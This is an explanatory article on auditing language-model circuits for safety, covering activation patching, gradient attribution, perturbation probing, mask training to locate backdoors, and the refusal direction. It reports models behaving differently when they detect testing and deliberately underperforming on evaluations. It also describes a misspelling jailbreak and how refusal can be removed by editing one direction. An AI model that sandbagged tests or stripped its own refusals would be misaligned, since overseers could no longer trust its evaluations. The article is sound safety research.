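# Auditing neural network circuits for safety: finding the components that could produce unsafe behaviour

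## Components, circuits and the idea of a safety audit

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, behaves as it does because of billions of numbers set during training. Engineers do not write the steps it follows to answer a question or refuse a dangerous request. In a circuit audit, the auditor tries to recover some of these steps. The auditor searches the trained network for parts that produce or suppress an unsafe behaviour, then alters them to see whether the behaviour changes. The techniques come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how networks compute their outputs.

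### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models share one design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that revise them. The model then converts the final list into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine how likely each token is to come next. Each run produces only one token, so the model must run again for every token in a paragraph, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues explain in *PatchLens* (2026), which describes a browser tool that lets non-experts experiment with these internals.

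The residual stream is the running list of numbers at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token and the outputs of all the layers so far. A part in the second layer can therefore affect a part in the tenth directly. This addition also makes audits practical, because an experimenter can subtract or replace one contribution without changing the rest of the sum.

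Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each head moves information between tokens by reading from the stream at earlier positions and adding to it at a later one. The MLP works on each position separately and consists of neurons, each of which produces a single number, its activation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, in each of five models of two to four billion parameters.

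Individual neurons are often a poor unit of study, though they seem the natural choice, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. The same network forms a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car signal in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers call this spreading superposition, and suggest that it lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons. Under superposition, a concept corresponds to a particular mixture of activations across many neurons, or a direction in the space of all possible activations.

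Researchers now often extract such directions with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite each activation pattern as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Dario Amodei reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his company, Anthropic, had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, and he guessed that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. The labels researchers give these features are not fully reliable. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had taken to mean "God" but that could also respond to text that was only awe-inspiring or had no logical connection to God. It also reports that different teams mapping the same model produced different maps. Attention heads are no safer a choice, because a single head can also serve several unrelated purposes, as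 *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out.

A component is a part of the network that an auditor can measure or change on its own, such as an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature or a direction in activation space. A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that is responsible for a given behaviour. The main difficulty is showing that the components are responsible, because a component may be active whenever the behaviour occurs and still contribute nothing to it. To test whether it contributes, an auditor has to change the component and check whether the behaviour changes.

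### Ablation and activation patching

The components of a neural network are like clerks in a loan office who handle each file in turn. Each clerk reads everything in the file and adds one slip, and a manager at the end decides by what the slips add up to. If Ann's application succeeds and Ben's fails, an inspector can study the fourth clerk's contribution in two ways. One is ablation, which means removing that clerk's slip from Ann's file and checking whether she is still approved. The other is activation patching, which means replacing the fourth clerk's slip in Ben's file with the one from Ann's and letting the later clerks carry on as usual. If Ben now gets his loan, that slip carried the information that separated the two cases.

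Components in a model add their activations to the residual stream, which later components read. The crudest form of ablation sets an activation to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the activation's usual level, so many researchers substitute an average activation instead.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains patching with a factual example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. The experimenter measures how far the model's scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for every component of interest. What the experiment can find depends on how the two prompts differ. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with the Louvre prompt locates the components that process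 the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence would locate those that process language, and a pair that differs only in whether it asks for the city or the country would locate those that select which fact to retrieve.

The direction of the swap also matters. Putting an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't show it tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse swap tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. These results can differ. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that a patching result covers only the kind of prompts used in the test. This restriction matters much more for a safety claim than for the Colosseum example.

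### How the idea of an audit developed

The proposal to use interpretability as a safety check is older than most of these methods. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) described the hopes of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah replied that the description was pretty accurate. He hoped that developers would use every available tool to examine what a system had learned before releasing it, and would discard it and train again if they found something dangerous. To measure progress, the team used an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a colleague had to work out the alteration from the internals alone, without looking at the errors. The post includes a caveat that still applies, which is that the plan works as long as the system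 is not actively trying to deceive the tools.

*Zoom In* followed in March 2020 and supplied the vocabulary of features and circuits. Working on image classifiers, Olah and colleagues traced how a network builds a curve detector from simpler line and curve detectors, and how a car detector combines windows above with wheels below. They wanted claims that an experiment could refute. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. They acknowledged that statements about circuits are "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior", and could only hope that, with enough effort, large claims would break down into small ones. The next year, Elhage and colleagues extended this work to language models. They were explicitly motivated by safety, because developers and users kept discovering problematic behaviour years after a model's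 training had ended.

The case that later work returns to most often comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Since John is the giver, the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time. The task does not test safety, but it is convenient because the answer is a single token and the experimenter can vary names, places and word order at will. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still chose it for those reasons.

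Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads in seven groups. The core of the circuit has three steps. Some heads mark the second "John" as a repeat. Another group carries that signal to the end of the sentence. There, the signal steers the last group, the "name movers", away from John, and they copy the remaining name into the output. A few other heads push the correct name's score down, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes.

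When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, leaving the MLPs untouched, the circuit kept 87% of the model's usual margin between the two names. But when they knocked out all the name movers in the full model, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads that had been idle took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found discrepancies nearly as large as the whole effect. So a circuit can reproduce a behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what the model does after someone removes some of its components, which is a problem for auditors who hope to delete harmful ones.

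The same work also includes a small but nearly complete audit. Since the circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, the researchers guessed that repeating both names would disrupt it, and added a sentence that mentions Mary again. The model then favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead, as a control, did not have this effect. The researchers had used their knowledge of the circuit to predict a failure, though they concede that someone could have found these sentences without it, given enough effort.

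Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that runs the patching experiments systematically. It works back from the output to the input and prunes the connections that are not needed for the task. A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), says that ACDC rediscovered the complete IOI circuit. The 2023 paper claims only that ACDC recovers most of a circuit, as judged against earlier manual work, and this more modest claim is the better one to rely on.

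By 2025 a leading developer, Anthropic, had made the audit a stated aim. Amodei described a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to catch a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, and set the company the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

### Components that produce harm and components that hold it back

The IOI circuit contains heads that raise the score of an answer and heads that lower it, and the components examined in a safety audit can be divided in a similar way. Some components produce harmful output. In a model with a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger), these would include whatever detects the trigger and whatever turns that detection into the bad response. Other components restrain the model. The best-known example is a direction in chat models. According to work that Sharkey and colleagues review,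 the refusal of harmful requests causally depends on this direction.

Auditors have to search differently for components that produce unsafe behaviour and components that restrain it. To find a producer, they need prompts on which the model misbehaves, and they remove components until the misbehaviour weakens. This search fails on a model that refuses every request in the test set, because there is no harmful output to measure. To find a restraint, they remove components while the model is refusing and check whether harmful output appears.

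A producer is a candidate for removal, while a restraint is something to protect. Finding a restraint can also reveal a weakness. If refusal depends on one direction, anyone who can edit the model's internals can switch it off, and the harmful ability behind it may be fully intact. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that training a model to refuse tends to alter it only shallowly, so a little further training may undo the effect. A model can therefore behave well because it lacks a dangerous ability or because something is suppressing one, and an auditor cannot tell which from a record of good answers.

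### What behavioural tests leave open

Testing outputs takes far less effort than auditing circuits, and it catches many problems. Its most obvious weakness is that testers can try only a finite number of inputs, so they will miss a backdoor that responds to one odd phrase unless they happen to include that phrase. Amodei makes a similar complaint about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. He says developers learn that a jailbreak exists only when somebody finds it by trial and error.

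Another weakness of output testing is that a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Sharkey and colleagues list deliberate underperformance on evaluations among the dangers that output testing may miss. Anthropic built a detector for the internal signature of being under test and ran it on Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the signature was present between 8% and 17% of the time. Good behaviour in those cases is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. Measuring the problem required examining the model's internals, which is a reason to examine them in a safety audit.

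In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) contrasts the claims that safety requires, such as "a model will never lie", with those machine learning usually makes, which concern average performance over a given range of inputs. He hopes, though he calls this highly speculative, that auditors could check a complete list of a model's features from end to end instead of facing an endless number of possible inputs.

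No one has such a list for a large model, and without it a circuit audit shares part of the weakness of output testing. Patching compares runs on prompts that the auditor chose. If none of them contains the trigger, the components that respond to it stay inactive and the search misses them, just as an output test would. Even a component that is found may have a backup, or may serve many behaviours besides the harmful one; Li and Subramani found that removing one task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks often damaged other tasks about as much. A different analyst might have settled on a different circuit, and an unanticipated harm may run through components that nobody examined. An audit's finding covers certain components on certain inputs, but a claim that the model is safe covers every component and every input the model will ever meet. The question for a circuit audit is when, and with how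 much further evidence, such a finding supports that claim.

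## Setting up the audit and searching for components

Before searching, an auditor has to choose a behaviour to examine, prompts to compare, a way to turn the model's output into a number, and a kind of component to look for. A bad choice is rarely obvious, because the search still returns a list of components. Those components may be responsible for something other than the behaviour the auditor had in mind.

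### The behaviour, the prompts and the measurement

An auditor needs to search for something specific that the model does on some inputs and not on others, such as refusing a request or agreeing with a false statement. "The model is unsafe" is too vague. Even a specific description can be too broad or too narrow. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in a small model, Qwen3.5-2B. Over several turns of conversation, the model gave way to the user on 36.7% of 30 questions. With 20 neurons disabled, it never gave way, but it became worse at correcting a user's mistake in a single exchange. An auditor who measured only the longer conversations would have missed this side effect. The researchers concluded that these neurons govern second-guessing, which helps the model catch wrong answers but also makes it doubt right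 ones.

Next, the auditor collects pairs of prompts, each with a "clean" prompt that elicits the behaviour and a "corrupted" prompt that does not. These names come from research on ordinary tasks and are awkward in safety work, where the clean prompt may be a request for a weapon. Li and Subramani built 1,000 pairs for each of six tasks, altering each prompt just enough to change its correct answer. The alteration has to be small because the search picks up whatever differs between the two prompts, as with the Colosseum prompts.

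Such pairs are harder to build for harmful requests than for questions about landmarks. Liu and colleagues swapped neighbouring letters inside the dangerous word, so that "methamphetamine" became "metahmphetamine". People can still read the word, but the model receives different tokens and often fails to recognise it, which is why the trick began as a jailbreak. For sycophancy the researchers paired true premises with false ones, and for arithmetic they swapped digits. They admit they chose these alterations by rule of thumb. When they tried three kinds of alteration for sycophancy, 30 to 35 of the top 50 neurons stayed the same, so the other 15 to 20 depended on how they had built the pairs.

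The misspelled pairs will also miss components that respond to the meaning of the request however the user spells it. Both versions ask for the same dangerous thing, so such a component should be about equally active on both. The comparison can reveal only components that depend on recognising the keyword.

The auditor also needs a number that rises and falls with the behaviour. Chat models tend to commit themselves in the first token of a reply: a refusal starts with a word like "I" or "Sorry", and a compliant answer with "Sure" or "Here". Liu and colleagues therefore used the logit gap:

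F = (average logit of the refusal tokens) − (average logit of the compliance tokens)

A positive F predicts refusal and a negative F predicts compliance. In three families of models, the prediction matched what the model then wrote for 94% to 100% of harmful prompts. With "No" and "Yes" as the two sets of tokens, the same formula measures whether a model disagrees with the user. Computing F takes little compute because the model only has to reach its first token. F also captures partial effects. For example, a patch that moves F from 4.0 to 1.0 has a large effect, but the model still refuses, so a count of refusals would not change.

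However, the gap measures only how the reply begins. Liu and colleagues found 50 neurons whose removal changed the form of the reply to 80% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. When they checked the full replies, they found that the edited model had complied with only three requests, each time with a disclaimer. The neurons control which stock phrasing the model uses to refuse, and have little to do with whether it refuses. If the researchers had checked only the first token, they might have mistaken these neurons for the components behind refusal.

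The choice of tokens also matters. When the researchers scored an entirely different refusal token, only 30% of the neurons on the new list were also on the original one. They say this is expected because a different token defines a different circuit. That is reasonable, but a reader of an audit that describes "the refusal circuit" would not guess that the circuit depends on which opening word the auditor scored. An audit report should therefore list the tokens used.

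### Heads, neurons, features and directions

Attention heads and MLP blocks are the easiest components to search because there are few enough for an auditor to test each one individually, even in a model with billions of parameters. However, they are coarse, since a head or block that matters for one behaviour often matters for many others.

Neurons are several hundred times more numerous and give a finer picture. Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their task than circuits made of heads and blocks, though less consistent from one prompt to the next. Neurons are also part of the original network, so the auditor can switch one off without first training another model to find it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that accounting for a behaviour takes no more neurons than learned features.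 Their gradient-based search finds circuits of about 100 neurons.

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons seemed to do several unrelated jobs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. If features do correspond to single concepts, an auditor can search for "deception" or "weapons", which might not be possible with neurons. But the autoencoder only approximates the model's activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which may degrade the predictions further.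 The estimate is old and rests on extrapolation, and later autoencoders may do better. Still, a search over features cannot find anything in the parts of an activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

An auditor can also look for a single direction in the residual stream. If a behaviour corresponds to one, the auditor can strengthen or weaken the behaviour with one edit, however many neurons contribute to it. But not every behaviour corresponds to a single direction. Liu and colleagues found a direction that switched a model's output from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts, but the method worked in only three of the 19 models they tested. It also failed for mathematics, code and factual recall. Even when the method works, it does not identify which heads or neurons produce the direction.

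Auditors can combine these units in one search. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding safety circuits, can look for attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer at the same time. It can also search for individual weights or whole layers.

### The dispute over neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the main argument for preferring learned features. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. The claim attracted attention partly because he had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for fox faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's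 shell. Cammarata also rejects the other famous example from *Zoom In*, in which a network seemed to store its car signal in neurons for dogs. He says that no later part of the network reads that combination back out, and that he knows of no second published example.

Cammarata's estimates for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He argues that many of the apparent mixtures result from a neuron branching out during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

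Cammarata says these percentages depend on judgement. They change with how weak an activation the analyst counts and with what the analyst accepts as "one thing", and he advises against relying on them as precise scores. In 2023 his project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, but the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. A better comparison is within GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. That is still a very large increase, though the tools and the standard of judgement have changed.

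Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures. This is a serious complaint, because almost any neuron has only one "job" if the word is defined loosely enough.

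Nanda also argues that even if Cammarata's percentages were right, it would be hard to guarantee that researchers understood everything a neuron does. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. An auditor who read the labels one at a time would find nothing wrong, because each would be accurate and harmless.

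Two groups published further evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every run, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what makes each neuron fire. Using these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, but say the number of roles is usually small.

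This is good evidence that most strong activations are understandable, but weaker evidence about safety. The 95% figure comes from a comparison with random text, which is an easy test. The description "fires on boats" would pass even if the neuron fired only on shipwrecks. The 2.9% figure is an average over ordinary text. A dangerous behaviour that appears once in a million prompts could depend on some of the weak activations the researchers switched off, and the average would hardly change.

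Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds "John" in two unrelated settings: when a text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns the evangelist John. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So a neuron can be easy to label and still contribute only a small part of a behaviour.

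Cammarata makes a strong case that auditors can start with neurons without first training an autoencoder. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But Nanda is right that labels alone cannot show that a model is safe. Even 350,000 neurons can form about 61 billion pairs, and a harmful combination may involve more than two neurons.

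The dispute matters less to an auditor who already knows which behaviour to look for, because they can rank components by their effect on the output and interpret them afterwards. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. For years it mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into components, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says it now gives more attention to immediate safety work, such as tracing the causes of particular unwanted behaviours.

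### Patching one component at a time

The most direct way to search is to patch every component in turn. Suppose that a model refuses to answer "How do I make nerve gas at home?" and its logit gap, or margin, is 4.0. It happily answers "How do I make pancakes at home?" and its margin there is −1.0. The auditor runs the nerve gas prompt and saves all the activations. The auditor then runs the pancake prompt with the output of one attention head replaced by its saved value, and the margin comes out at 2.5. The share of the margin that the patch has restored is

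(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 0.7

A share of 0 means that the patch had no effect on the margin, and a share of 1 means that it restored the whole margin. The shares of different heads can add up to far more than 1, because an earlier head that feeds information to this one might restore 0.8 on its own. A share of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that this head is responsible for 70% of the margin.

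This result also doesn't show that the head detects harmful requests. The nerve gas prompt is both more dangerous than the pancake prompt and more closely related to chemistry. If the model is slightly more likely to refuse chemistry questions in general, a head that detects chemistry could produce the same result. The auditor can check by pairing the nerve gas prompt with "How do I make oxygen gas at home?", which is about chemistry but harmless. Suppose that the margin on this prompt is also −1.0, and that patching the head raises it only to −0.9. The share restored is then 0.1 / 5.0, or 0.02. The head is about as active for oxygen as for nerve gas, so replacing one activation with the other changes almost nothing. With only the pancake pair, the auditor would have reported a chemistry head as a safety mechanism. Protecting that head would not stop the model from helping with harmful requests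 unrelated to chemistry, such as burglary.

A pair can also mislead if the behaviour hardly changes between its two prompts. If the margins are 0.3 and 0.1, a patch that happens to raise the lower one to 0.5 restores a share of 2.0. The share is this large because the increase of 0.4 is divided by the original gap of only 0.2. Auditors should check that the behaviour clearly changes within each pair before they average the results.

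Patching takes a lot of compute. Each pair needs two ordinary runs, plus one run for every component. For the largest model in Li and Subramani's study, patching each of the 1,188 heads and MLP blocks on 1,000 pairs would take about 1.2 million runs, or a little over three hours at a hundred runs a second. Patching all 350,208 neurons would take about 350 million runs, or 40 days at the same speed. Patching each token position separately would take even more runs.

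### Estimating every patch from gradients

To save computation, researchers often use gradients to estimate the effect of each patch without carrying it out. The gradient of the margin with respect to an activation is the rate at which the margin changes when that activation changes slightly. A backward pass, which developers also use to train networks, computes this rate for every activation at once. Multiplying the rate by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives an estimate of the patch's effect.

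The estimate can be badly wrong if the rate changes along the way. In a hypothetical case, raising an activation from 0 to 1 lifts the margin from −1.0 to 4.0, and raising it further has no effect. The activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 4 on the clean one, so a real patch would add 5.0 to the margin. The gradient on the clean prompt is 0, because the margin has stopped rising, which gives an estimate of 4 × 0 = 0. The gradient on the corrupted prompt is 5, which gives an estimate of 4 × 5 = 20.

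Li and Subramani used a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, which reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs:

score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × (average gradient at m points along the path)

If the activation in the example rises steadily along the path, the gradients at activations of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 are 5, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 1.25, and 4 × 1.25 gives the correct answer of 5.0. In real networks, the score is still an approximation. The method moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so all the activations change together, whereas a real patch changes only one.

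It needs very little compute, though. With five points, each pair needs two runs to record the activations, then five forward and five backward passes. A set of 1,000 pairs therefore takes 12,000 passes, whether the auditor wants scores for a thousand heads or for 350,000 neurons. Backward passes need more memory, about three times as much in total according to Liu and colleagues. Li and Subramani also tried relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. It replaces the gradient with a signal that passes credit for the output back through the layers without losing any. The two methods often pick out different components.

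The auditor still has to turn the scores into a circuit. Li and Subramani took the highest-scoring components for each prompt, for example the top 10%, and kept those that appeared in the top group for at least half of the prompts. The auditor chooses both cut-offs. Looser cut-offs let in components that hardly matter, while stricter ones drop components that matter only for certain kinds of request.

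An auditor can save compute by estimating a score for every component and then patching only the few hundred that score highest. Patching will show which of those scores were too high, but the auditor will miss any component whose score was wrongly close to zero, because it is never tested. Missing a component is the worse error in a safety audit, so it makes sense to patch a random sample of the low-scoring components too.

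### Finding a direction from averages

Finding a direction takes much less calculation. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the idea with an imaginary three-neuron model. A researcher gives the model many texts about cats and averages each neuron's activation. The result, [0.8, 0, 0.35], defines a direction in the space of possible activations.

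On its own, this average includes everything that texts about cats have in common, including being about animals and being in English. Researchers usually remove some of this by subtracting the average for a comparison set:

direction = (average activation on texts with the property) − (average activation on texts without it)

If texts about other animals average [0.2, 0, 0.35], the difference is [0.6, 0, 0]. The third neuron was responding to something both sets share, so its value cancels out. To look for a refusal direction, the auditor replaces the cat texts with harmful requests and the other animal texts with harmless ones. The auditor then takes the averages at a chosen layer and token position.

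Once the auditor has a direction, they can easily remove it by measuring how far each activation extends along it and subtracting that component. In the three-neuron model, the direction lies entirely along the first neuron, so an activation of [0.5, 0.2, 0.1] becomes [0, 0.2, 0.1]. If the model then stops refusing harmful requests, the direction was contributing to the refusals.

The search takes one forward pass per prompt and no gradients. The prompts don't have to be paired, but the two sets do have to match on average. If the harmful requests are mostly about chemistry and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, the difference will include a good deal of chemistry. Larger sets don't fix this, because they only make the estimate of the wrong difference more precise.

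### Perturbation probing

Liu and colleagues designed perturbation probing to find the neurons that produce a direction such as refusal. The method combines two facts about each neuron. Every MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. From the model's weights alone, the researchers can calculate how much one unit of activation raises or lowers the logit gap through this direct addition. They call this the coupling, c. They then run the model on the original prompt and on the altered one, for instance with the misspelled keyword, and record how much the neuron's activation changes. This is the response, Δa. The importance of the neuron is

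I = c × Δa

Suppose a neuron has a coupling of 0.5, and misspelling the keyword lowers its activation from 2.0 to 0.4. Its importance is 0.5 × (−1.6) = −0.8, so its direct contribution to the gap falls by 0.8. Another neuron, perhaps one that detects typing errors, might react much more strongly to the misspelling, but if its coupling is zero, its importance is zero. A neuron that strongly promotes refusal but is equally active on both prompts also has an importance of zero.

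The researchers emphasise that the score has a sign, because neurons that push in opposite directions partly cancel out when removed together. When they ignored coupling and chose neurons by the size of their response, removing 50 neurons had less effect than removing 10. However, their algorithm combines the scores from different prompts with a root mean square, which discards the sign. An auditor who wants to distinguish the neurons that promote refusal from those that oppose it has to record the signs separately.

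Ranking the neurons takes two forward passes for each prompt, and checking the top 50 takes about 150 more. The researchers remove the neurons to see whether refusal weakens, copy their activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one to see whether refusal appears, and restore their original values on a misspelled prompt to see whether the gap recovers. For a model with four billion parameters, the whole procedure takes less than ten minutes on one specialised chip.

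This speed depends on some simplifications. The coupling counts only what a neuron adds directly to the output, so the method will underrate an early neuron that works by influencing later layers. It also assumes that the effects of different neurons add up. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption on 105 pairs of neurons in four models. In one of them, Qwen3-4B, the effect of removing two neurons together differed from the sum of their separate effects by about 2% on average. But that average covers only neurons with a measurable effect of their own, and the researchers acknowledge that the test cannot rule out interactions between neurons whose individual effects are too small to detect, which is the kind of combination that worries Nanda.

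The results also vary a lot between models. Removing the neurons that the method found lowered the refusal gap by 61% in a Qwen model but did not lower it in a Gemma model. Gemma does refuse harmful requests, so it must have components that produce refusals. The researchers think that an extra normalisation step after each MLP shields the MLP's output from this kind of edit. To predict such failures, they offer a quick check that compares how much the last MLP contributes to the gap with how much of the gap is already in the residual stream before that layer. If the MLP contributes relatively little, removing neurons is unlikely to have much effect.

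Perturbation probing does not consistently beat gradient methods either. When Liu and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked neurons from Qwen3-4B, the gap fell by 56.2% with the perturbation-probing ranking and by 40.7% with the best of three gradient methods. On Llama, the gradient methods did better. An auditor starting on an unfamiliar model would do well to try both, and should not treat an empty result from one as evidence that there is nothing to find.

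### Training a mask

Most of the methods so far score components individually. Yu and colleagues' SafeSeek searches for a whole set at once. It attaches a switch, called a mask, to every unit in the network. When a switch is at 1 the unit works normally, and when it is at 0 the unit contributes nothing. All the switches start very close to 1, so at first the model behaves as usual. Training then adjusts them to minimise

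(difference between the outputs of the full model and the masked model) + λ × (sum of the switches)

The first term measures faithfulness using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The second term encourages sparsity by adding a penalty, λ, for every unit that stays on. If λ is 0.01, training will tend to switch a unit off unless doing so would increase the divergence by more than 0.01. A higher λ gives a smaller circuit that reproduces the model less accurately.

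Training makes small adjustments, which don't work on a switch that can only be on or off. Yu and colleagues therefore give each switch a hidden value that can vary smoothly between 0 and 1. When the model runs, the switch is on if its hidden value is above a threshold such as 0.5, and off otherwise. The training calculation ignores the threshold and adjusts the hidden value as if the switch had moved smoothly too. Researchers call this a straight-through estimator. Because every switch is fully on or off whenever the model runs, the auditor gets the same circuit that was tested in training and doesn't have to round any values afterwards.

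Since every run tests many switches together, the search can find components that matter only in combination. The number of runs depends on how long the training takes, not directly on the number of components. But the auditor has to run many backward passes through the whole model and choose λ.

The preference for small circuits can exclude backup components. If either of two heads can produce a refusal, the masked model needs only one of them, and training switches the other off because this lowers the penalty by λ. The resulting circuit reproduces the behaviour faithfully, but removing it from the full model may have little effect, because the omitted head can still produce the refusal. Switching a unit off also sets its output to zero, so some units may stay in the circuit only because a zero output disrupts the model.

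To locate backdoors, Yu and colleagues train two masks together, with a penalty for overlap between them. One must preserve normal behaviour even when the trigger appears, and the other must produce the attacker's chosen output whenever it appears. In one test, the method narrowed the backdoor to 0.42% of the model. Training the masks requires prompts containing the trigger and examples of the output it produces, so the method works only on a backdoor the auditor already knows about.

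## Components found to produce or hold back unsafe output

Most published searches, like SafeSeek's search for backdoors, begin with a behaviour the researchers already know how to elicit. Researchers have found components that hold back harmful output, components that produce it, and a few that produce it indirectly by weakening a restraint. They have studied refusal more than any other safety behaviour.

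### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream, which the researchers calculated from average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful instructions in JailbreakBench. When the researchers removed the direction throughout the network, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions. The researchers concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

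*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a direction can control refusal even in a language model without attention heads. The model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, instead carries information from token to token in a running state. A single rotation of the coordinates turned a transformer's refusal direction into one that controlled refusal in Falcon-Mamba.

The same study shows how easily a search can pick the wrong component. A simple classifier could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the step size, a quantity that Falcon-Mamba uses when it updates its state. The classifier scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the step size only reflects whether the prompt is harmful and does not control whether the model refuses.

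### Safety heads and safety neurons

Other researchers in 2024 looked for individual components. Zhou and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time and measured how far the probability of a refusal fell. Yu and colleagues, who review this work, give the score as

score = average over harmful prompts of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal without the head))

Suppose removing a head lowers the probability of refusal from 0.9 to 0.3 on one prompt and raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 on another. These changes count as 0.6 and 0 in the score, for an average of 0.3, although the probability falls by an average of only 0.1. A head that always works against refusal gets a score of 0, so this search cannot find it.

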